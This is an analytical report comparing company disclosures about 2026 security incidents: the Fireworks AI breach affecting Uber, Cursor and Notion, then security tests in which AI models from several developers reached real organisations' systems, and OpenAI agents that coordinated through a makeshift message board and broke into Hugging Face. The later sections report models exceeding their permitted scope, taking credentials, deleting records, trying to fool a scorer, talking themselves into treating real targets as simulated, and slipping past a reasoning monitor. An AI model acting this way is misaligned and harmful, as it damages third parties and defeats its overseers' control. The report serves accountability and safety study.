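Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies, which send it data to process. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' notices, describes two stages of disclosure. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached keys and other secrets that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs. At that point, it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets.

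On 9 November, Fireworks reported that the intruders had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Part of this came from a second intrusion on 24 October, when the attackers got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks was therefore tracing part of its own incident to a supplier while its customers were tracing theirs to Fireworks. It linked the attacks to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models.

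Uber was one of those customers. Attackers used credentials stolen from Fireworks to read images of driving licences, and took the personal details of 149,346 people in the United States, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) identifies them as Uber drivers. The images were in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the supplier's work. Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, and that the credentials gave no access to its other systems.

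That explanation is true but incomplete. Stolen credentials are normally valid, but an unusual location or an unusually large download can also trigger an alert. Uber disconnected the supplier and deleted or changed the credentials. This stops anyone from using Fireworks' access again, but the use of another supplier's stolen credentials could go unnoticed in the same way unless Uber also changed what triggers its alerts.

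In the fuller accounts, Uber built the storage and decided what to put in it, but summaries can easily omit this. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), an entry in an incident tracker, describes the attackers as getting into "Uber's account with that provider". A reader would reasonably conclude from this that Fireworks was responsible for protecting the storage.

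Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published two very different accounts. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October described a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace from which Cursor's users install add-ons. It told users how to check their computers, but did not mention Fireworks or any stolen data. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* gave a longer chain of events:

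1. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks.
3. A few of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
4. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, which held archived source code, customer support data and more credentials.
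5. With another stolen credential, the attacker put the tampered extension on the marketplace's cache, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor blamed a supplier for this chain but also acknowledged its own part, which few of the companies in these cases did. It introduced the chain with "It started at Fireworks", which sounds like blame-shifting, but it also wrote that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Most of the chain was in Cursor's control, and its repairs reflect that. It began scanning more of its own data for stray credentials, and restricted where its suppliers' credentials work from, so that a thief elsewhere can't use them.

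It would be unfair to criticize Cursor for its shorter first notice. Cursor published it on the day of the attack, when users urgently needed to know about the extension, and may not have traced the key yet. The notice also had a small error that a cautious company can hardly avoid. Cursor said it had no evidence that any other version of the extension was affected, but the later update listed a second one.

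Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks partly to classify users' chats with Notion AI for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Notion told customers that the attackers might have obtained chats from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and that the chats carried no labels showing who wrote them. The lack of labels does protect users, but it also makes the harm sound smaller than it may be, because people paste names, contracts and passwords into chats. On 17 November, *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Notion had also found exposed keys for third-party services.

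Notion's most serious complaint was that Fireworks had kept the chats at all. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German trade report, quotes Notion as saying it learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained the data despite a contractual promise not to. In its update, Fireworks did not mention Notion and said only that its main services keep no data by default and were not affected. Both companies' statements could be true if Notion's jobs ran on another service or with a different setting. In that case, someone chose that service or setting, and neither company has identified who.

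The four companies' accounts overlap more than those in the invented clinic case, because each company described at least one thing that it controlled:

| Company | Cause it placed elsewhere | Its own part, as it described it | Changes it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | A cloud provider's breach led to the second intrusion | Attackers misused its internal credentials | Replaced credentials, removed excess access, tightened networks and logging |
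| Uber | Attackers stole the supplier's credentials | It built the storage, and its alerts did not fire | Disconnected the supplier, deleted or changed credentials |
| Cursor | Fireworks exposed a key | It issued the key, shared the data and left credentials in it | Restricted where credentials work, scanned for secrets, left Fireworks |
| Notion | Fireworks kept data it had promised not to keep | It sent users' chats to Fireworks for Insights | Switched off Insights, stopped serving models through Fireworks, planned an audit of critical suppliers |

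*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Fireworks' repairs in the most detail. They include withdrawing unnecessary high-level permissions, which indicates that excess permissions contributed to the incident. Fireworks did not mention this factor in its description of the attack.

Fireworks has not explained how the attackers first got its internal credentials, and David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents. The dates suggest that the attackers may have used more than one route. They reached Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks alerted Uber two days later. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report, the access was confirmed on 13 October. Notion heard from Fireworks only on 2 November, which might mean that Fireworks was slow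 to warn it or that the attackers took Notion's data in the second intrusion.

The missing date matters even more for Cursor. Its update omits when the attacker first used the key and when Fireworks warned Cursor about it. If Cursor was warned by 9 October, it had almost three weeks to cancel the key and replace the credentials in the shared data before the tampered extension appeared. If the first warning came from its own monitoring in late October, the lesson is mainly about how quickly suppliers tell their customers. The public accounts are consistent with either version, and each would require different fixes.

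Evidence may also have disappeared for good reasons. On 3 November, Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and had its data there deleted, KIberblick reports. Notion then believed that the attackers had reached only synthetic test data. Three days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken real customer data. The deletion protected customers from another theft, and Fireworks could still identify the stolen chats. But an outside investigator trying to establish how long Fireworks had kept the chats, and under which setting, might now have less evidence.

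### What the three cases have in common

In each case the outside cause was real. Attackers broke into Inbenta and Fireworks, and another driver hit the pedestrian first. This makes the cases harder than one in which a company lies, because checking whether the accusation is true would not reveal what the company's account leaves out. Because the accusation is true, it could also help the company's reputation, as blaming a supplier did in some of the experiments.

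Ticketmaster, Uber and Cursor had also each decided how much a supplier's code or credentials could reach. Ticketmaster let Inbenta's code run beside its customers' card numbers. Uber and Cursor gave Fireworks access to storage that held driving licences and stray passwords. Limiting that access makes a supplier's security failure much less harmful, and the customer can usually do it alone. Cruise doesn't fit this pattern, since it had no supplier to restrict and the missing factor was its own car's behaviour.

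Nearly all the first accounts were narrower than the later ones, but not for the same reason. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging when the company left it out of its account. No comparable evidence shows what staff at Fireworks, Cursor and Notion knew on the day, so their first accounts may have been narrow because the companies were still investigating or because they were hiding what they had found. Ticketmaster is in between, because it had received plenty of warnings but its staff seem not to have believed them.

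Outsiders with their own evidence did much to correct the companies' accounts. Banks could see fraud on the cards of Ticketmaster customers without asking Ticketmaster, and another agency could tell California's Department of Motor Vehicles that Cruise's car had moved again. Uber's notices to state authorities revealed a harm that Fireworks' first bulletin had not covered. Fireworks may even have been correct when it said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, because Uber's files were in Uber's own storage.

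Three cases can't show how often any of this happens, and these three are unusual because disputed incidents leave more documents than cooperative ones. The ICO's account of Ticketmaster is detailed partly because Ticketmaster contested nearly every finding, in three sets of written arguments and a set of comments on the draft. If Ticketmaster and Inbenta had agreed in April 2018 that the chatbot should come off the payment page, the only public record might be a short notice to customers. A successful cover-up would leave even less. The cases probably overstate how much companies argue after an incident, and they can't show how many misleading accounts nobody contradicted.

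## What did four AI developers say about a test-environment failure they shared?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and in some cases took data, during security tests by the same vendor, Irregular. The models' task was to find information hidden in a simulated company's network. Because the vendor and at least part of the fault were the same, the differences between the developers' accounts partly reflect what each company chose to mention. All four pointed to Irregular or its test environment, but only Anthropic described in any detail what it had failed to do itself.

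### Who told whom

The disclosures began when OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
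|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reaches real systems; Anthropic finds out in August |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three other incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
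| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to contact three victims, reaching two |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident to reporters |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces changes to its tests and to its rules for vendors |
| 9 September | Anthropic revises its July account and adds the January incident |
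| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents after the *Wall Street Journal* approaches it |

Some press coverage gets this sequence slightly wrong. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. An Irregular spokesperson said much the same to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. But Anthropic says it told Irregular, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Constantin also dates the incidents to May, which is right for Google's but not for Anthropic's. The same article says OpenAI blamed a "misunderstanding", which was Anthropic's word.

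Anthropic therefore seems to be the only one of the four that found its own incidents, and it found them by rereading old records. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed anything during the runs, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either.

The number of separate failures is also unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. OpenAI's incident and one of Anthropic's fit that description, and Google's do too, according to Sabin. Anthropic's other two July incidents involved different scenarios, and Anthropic reports no matching name in either. An open internet connection was probably common to all the incidents. Choosing a company name that matched no real domain would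 have prevented some of them, but not the one that worries Anthropic most.

The public statements also can't be used to work out the total number of victims. Irregular says models from several developers targeted the same domain, so more than one developer may have counted the same organisation.

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had the same problem. If Irregular had notified every affected developer by late July, it already knew about Google. But it didn't deny that other clients were affected, and it may have owed Google confidentiality. Its post is harder to defend, because it says Irregular waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), which covers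 Google's admission, refers to an earlier report by Irregular with the same explanation. If that report was this post, its first readers would have wrongly concluded that every affected developer had already come forward.

### What each company admitted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular published their own accounts. Meta sent a statement to reporters, including those at CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*) and Maundrill (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026). Google also sent reporters a statement, and Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) collects what the company told different outlets.

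| Company | Cause named | Own part admitted | Harm stated | Comparison with others | Remedies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the internet connection open | Did not check the connection, watch the runs live or review records thoroughly enough | Models took credentials, reached a database and affected 15 outside systems | Its case differs from OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, mostly for the better | More monitoring, stricter checks on vendors, an outside review |
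| OpenAI, 4 August | A "misconfiguration" in the testing environment | None for this incident | A model got into one website; no known impact beyond the site's own data | No sophisticated escape; other labs had related incidents | A review of how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and notification with testers |
| Meta, 5 August | A "misconfiguration by Irregular" | None | A model exploited a flaw in one outside service | Similar to other companies' cases | A "full retrospective" |
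| Google, 18 September | "Mistaken identity" | None reported | Access to three companies' websites, but no damage | None reported | Changes that the vendor has made to its testing |
| Irregular, undated | Unintended internet access and a name that matched a real domain | Chose the name and missed the match | Models took credentials and reached a database; no customer's systems breached | Most leading models would have found the site easy to exploit | Name checks, more human review, clearer documents, a white paper |

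All four developers could have checked, or asked Irregular to prove, that the test environment had no internet connection. Meta's statement leaves this out, so it is defensive by the test applied to the clinics' chatbot. Meta also said it did not yet have all the facts, which is fair in the first week, but it had already named Irregular as the cause.

OpenAI's term "misconfiguration" is more neutral, because it describes a fault without identifying who made it or who should have caught it. OpenAI then promises to review nearly everything it does when it hires a tester, from agreeing the scope to deciding when a test must stop. Those repairs go well beyond the stated cause, as Ticketmaster's did. If OpenAI completes the review, the gaps in its explanation will matter less for safety, though other developers would have learned more if OpenAI had said which step it missed.

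Google had about seven weeks between Irregular's warnings and its statement, so it can't blame haste. Its security chief, Heather Adkins, said that the model "acted appropriately" because it stopped when it detected that it had reached a real company. Stopping was right, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information. But the model had already gained access three times, and the changes described in Google's statement are on the vendor's side.

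Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them examples of misalignment. That is an odd test for disclosure, because the three affected companies' systems were equally exposed whether or not the model was misaligned. A month later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Google's incidents would probably meet that definition, and the guidance recommends notifying the affected parties and the government and sharing information publicly.

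Irregular admitted more than three of the four AI developers did. Its assurance that no customer's systems were breached is irrelevant, because its customers are the AI developers and the victims were outsiders. It also noted that the site lacked several common security practices, and concluded that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. Weak security explains how the models got in, but not why some of them carried on after seeing signs that the site was real.

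Irregular may have played down the models' behaviour for commercial reasons. Its customers build those models, and they would presumably rather see the incident described as an "evaluation-environment issue" than as a problem with their products. So a supplier can also distort the lesson by accepting blame, if doing so protects the customers it depends on.

### Anthropic's "as if"

Anthropic's July post is the most candid of the five accounts and argues hardest for a favourable reading. It says both companies could have checked the internet connection, monitored the runs in real time and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also includes a quote that a company trying only to protect itself would have cut, in which one model reasoned that a step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, shortly before it reasoned its way to continuing.

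Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributes this to a blameless post-mortem culture, in which reviewers look for contributing factors without assigning fault. The words "as if" imply that the responsibility was not Anthropic's alone, so this is a weak admission. But the approach works well for choosing fixes, because it keeps engineers from ending their search once they trace a problem to Irregular.

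Immediately afterwards, the post lists four ways in which the case differs from OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. Benoit would file most of these under reducing offensiveness, since they set the act beside a worse one:

- Anthropic found the incidents through a "proactive review". It did, but the same post says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and the records of the earliest July incident had been there since April.
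- Its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. That makes the models look less alarming. It makes the supervision look worse, because an open connection is much easier to check for.
- The incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is about whether the model behaves as its developers intend.
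- Its most recent model stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that undermined the last two points. The company wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" about what the models believed, because it had relied on the models' own statements. It also found that the recent model may have stopped by luck. When researchers restarted that run from earlier points, the model continued attacking in most of the replays.

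The account of the harm changed too. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. The September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. But Anthropic also now believes that all 15 outside systems affected by Claude Mythos 5 belonged to security vendors that were deliberately examining suspicious software, which makes that number less worrying than it first sounded.

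Anthropic attributes the weaknesses in its July analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. That seems reasonable, since it published within a week of finding the incidents and said it would update the post. But the hurry affected the post's favourable and unfavourable claims differently. Anthropic could have reported what the models did and left the comparison with OpenAI for later.

### Which repair each label suggests

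Each label below is a fair description of something that went wrong, but a company would be wrong to treat its label as the whole cause.

| Label | Repair it suggests | What the repair would leave |
|---|---|---|
| "Misconfiguration by Irregular" (Meta) | Vendor management: inspect the vendor's work or hire another | The developer's own supervision and its model |
| "Misconfiguration" in the environment (OpenAI) | Network isolation: confirm before each run that the model can't get online | Tests that need internet access |
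| "Misunderstanding" (Anthropic, July) | A written set-up that both companies approve | Mistakes in carrying it out |
| "Mistaken identity" (Google) | Test instructions: list the permitted targets and forbid all others | Models that reinterpret the instructions |
| "Evaluation-environment issue" (Irregular) | Isolation, name checks and monitoring | The model's behaviour when these fail |
| "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" (Anthropic, September) | Model training | The open connection |

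In a misconfiguration, somebody knows the right setting and gets it wrong, whereas in a misunderstanding, each company may have set up what it thought the other wanted. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures for evaluations that typically did have internet access. Irregular also wrote in its post that such access is sometimes critical for realism. A quick connection test before each run would reveal the open connection under either explanation, but the tester would still need to know whether it was supposed to be open.

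The models sometimes couldn't complete the task they had been set, a factor that none of the labels covers. In two of Anthropic's three July incidents, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and then looked elsewhere. In the January incident, according to the September assessment, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Testers can address this by checking that an exercise has a solution and by giving the model a way to give up. Both fixes are easy and have little to do with isolation.

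Anthropic's repairs broadened along with its explanation of the failure. The July post mostly promised monitoring, secure test systems and vendor checks, though it also said that Anthropic would focus more training on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 had shown. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both operational security and alignment. The September assessment described new pre-release tests for the two behaviours, including an exercise with no permitted solution. The broader explanation probably did not cause the broader repairs, since the same investigation produced both, but a company that had stopped at "operational failure" would have had little reason to build those tests.

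### The case for an operational failure

The best argument for Anthropic's July reading is that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. Anthropic still believed this in September, after it had changed its mind about the models. It had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had asked it to attack something. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own, coordinated with each other or hid what they had done.

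The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. There is also a practical argument for fixing the environment, because engineers can quickly close a network connection and check that it is closed, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a trained model will stop in every unfamiliar situation.

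Axios, Sabin's news organisation, applied the operational reading to its own coverage. Its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape", because a misunderstanding had left the environment online. The correction is accurate, but it does not address whether the models did anything wrong, and a reader might take it to mean that they had not.

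### The case against it

The open connection would have done little harm if the models had stopped at the first good sign that their targets were real, so the connection and the models' behaviour were both contributing factors. The models responded to these signs differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. The internal research model eventually stopped, and Google says Gemini did too.

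These were different exercises, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's later experiments on Mythos 5 are more informative, because they kept the situation fixed and changed the evidence. In one, researchers took each piece of information the model had received and showed it, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so while working on the task.

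In another experiment, researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to its harmful plan and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If the model had been acting on a false belief, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. It avoided the original route in every replay only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

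The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that one clear sentence at the start of a ten-hour run may not be enough to fix the problem. But the model in these replays was already on the wrong course, and an early instruction might have kept it from starting down it.

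The cleanest comparison between models comes from a rebuilt version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The environment was the same, so the difference must come mainly from the models. Anthropic warns that these environments really were simulated, and that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating this in their output, which makes the 30% hard to interpret.

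The two kinds of failure can interact. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, as the model had. A company that classified the incident as operational might buy this kind of monitor and believe it had solved the problem. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

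The operational reading fits Gemini fairly well, if Google's description is accurate. It fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model knew the company was real, although it mostly assumed it had permission to attack and became less willing to do so when researchers added hints that it did not. The reading no longer seems tenable for Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed training exercises, which rewarded cheating, were partly responsible for that model's behaviour, but by September it had still found no definitive root cause.

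### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in the same weeks. It had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise on seven models. In ten of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The runs began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and both published the next day. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that officials briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery.

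AISI had no vendor to blame, and its account covers its own decisions well. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved.

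AISI also has less to lose from finding dangerous behaviour, because it exists to find it. It writes that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour" it was set up to uncover, which presents a failure of supervision partly as a success. Its incentives are roughly opposite to Irregular's. Irregular's customers would prefer explanations that blame the environment, whereas AISI's work seems more valuable if the explanation is about the model.

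The three organisations involved in the test stressed different facts about it. AISI called the behaviour sustained and potentially deceptive. OpenAI pointed out that its model was responsible for only two of the 19 actions and that nobody had told the models how they could use the internet. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was responsible for the other 17, noted that AISI had deliberately provided the internet access.

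This incident counts against the view that false information about internet access explains the Irregular cases. AISI's models had correct information about their access, and Mythos 5 still went beyond its task. AISI's counts imply that it did so in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), compared with one of 35 (about 3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap could be chance, and the runs weren't independent, because later models found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't tell whether the models thought the people they contacted were part of the exercise. But in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway, so neither a broken task nor a hidden internet connection fully explains the behavior.

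### What the companies delivered

Vendor oversight has changed the most, at least on paper. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and asked everyone who runs them to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the model offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
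- State what is in and out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim that might be false ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the outside tests and said that these practices were in place. The practices address most of the factors named in its July post, as well as the unsolvable tasks, which that post mentioned only in passing. Anthropic also admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. As in the calculation with three barriers, adding the missing layers may well do more than perfecting the one that failed.

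The August post still says, defensively, that Anthropic's "internal security posture" was not a contributing factor. A few paragraphs later, it says that the company's spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Both can be true if "internal" excludes anything that happens on a vendor's computers, but that exclusion is how the problem went unnoticed.

Irregular told Sabin in September that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. Its white paper on safe testing, which OpenAI had said it would take part in, seems not to have appeared by early December. The delay matters because Irregular's post left the hardest question, when a test should have internet access at all, for the white paper. AISI gave an update on 1 October on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

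No findings from the independent review seem to be public yet, but preparing for it has already uncovered a failure that Anthropic's own review had not found. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that their first search had missed, which included a record of the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

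By 9 September, METR and Anthropic had signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, which would have ended around early November, with an option to extend. In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this was a fairly light review of a different document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

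How much the public learns from the incident review will depend on similar terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and describe the important redactions in general terms. Anthropic will have another good reason to withhold material from the incident review, because the transcripts could identify the victims. METR could still report which contributing factors it examined and whether Anthropic removed any of them from the published version.

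## How did the account of the Hugging Face breach change?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next six weeks, public descriptions of the attacker changed from an unknown AI system to about 700 agents (running copies of a model with tools that let them act) run by OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted that some of its staff had seen warning signs as early as May. Most of the changes were ordinary corrections, but OpenAI's first statement left out embarrassing facts that people at the company already knew. The outside investigation that followed covered the models' behaviour, but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

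### From an unknown attacker to 700 agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first account of the breach on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's infrastructure, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but did not know which model was responsible. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available model that had none.

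Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said they had been trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, by taking the solutions from Hugging Face. OpenAI had run them without its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The statement did not say how many agents took part. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned only one model, although the article quoted OpenAI on the combination of models.

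More details came out in late July. The models had reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a product that companies use to store and install software packages. Its maker, JFrog, confirmed this a day before OpenAI named the product, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

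Hugging Face published its post-mortem at about the same time. According to the summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

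On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the chronology from the video of the talk, starting in May, two months earlier than previous accounts did. An agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began to reply, and the software became an unofficial message board. By the end of May, agents had found a way onto the internet.

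On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

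| Question | Answer in July | Answer in August |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No number | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| What was the earliest warning? | None mentioned | An internal team saw unauthorised activity in late May |
| How did OpenAI learn of its role? | Its security team discovered the activity | An alert on its own systems, then a conversation with Hugging Face |
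| Which other services did the agents use? | Four accounts on four services, unnamed | A customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and an account at an unnamed company, among others |
| Why did the models do it? | They were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Training had reinforced similar behaviour, many tasks seemed impossible, and agents influenced each other |

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, OpenAI said they had been after the solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding each other. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's post gives largely the same explanation, but the company's technical report from the same day still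 describes the models as trying to steal solutions. Developers who believed the July explanation might hide test solutions more carefully, which would do little to stop agents that already have the answers.

### "Discovered this anomalous activity internally"

OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then added that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In its August technical report, OpenAI gave a chronology that makes this sentence look very selective:

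1. On 13 July, the intrusion into Hugging Face came to an end. OpenAI had not noticed it.
2. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
3. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
4. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
5. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It also said that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation.

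The sentence is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems. But in context, a reader would think OpenAI had discovered the attack on Hugging Face, when in fact OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the activity behind the alert did not contribute to that attack.

In OpenAI's defence, the same statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side. OpenAI also found the stolen credentials itself, so it would probably have worked out the connection even if Hugging Face had said nothing publicly. Its staff told the more embarrassing version at Black Hat two weeks later. Still, OpenAI had these facts the day before it published the statement, so the need for further investigation doesn't explain the wording.

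The statement also left out several earlier chances to stop the agents, which matter more for safety. According to the August documents, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the software and let the tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

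Whoever drafted the July statement may not have known about the observation in May. But OpenAI's security staff had handled the takeover of Artifactory and reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The company therefore knew this was the second serious incident involving the same software in a month, but its statement mentioned only one. That was defensive framing by the test applied to the clinics' chatbot, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests.

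OpenAI's August technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post from the same month says that they "should have". Only the post's wording admits a failure, since a company can usually find something after an incident that could have warned it.

### Which changes were ordinary corrections?

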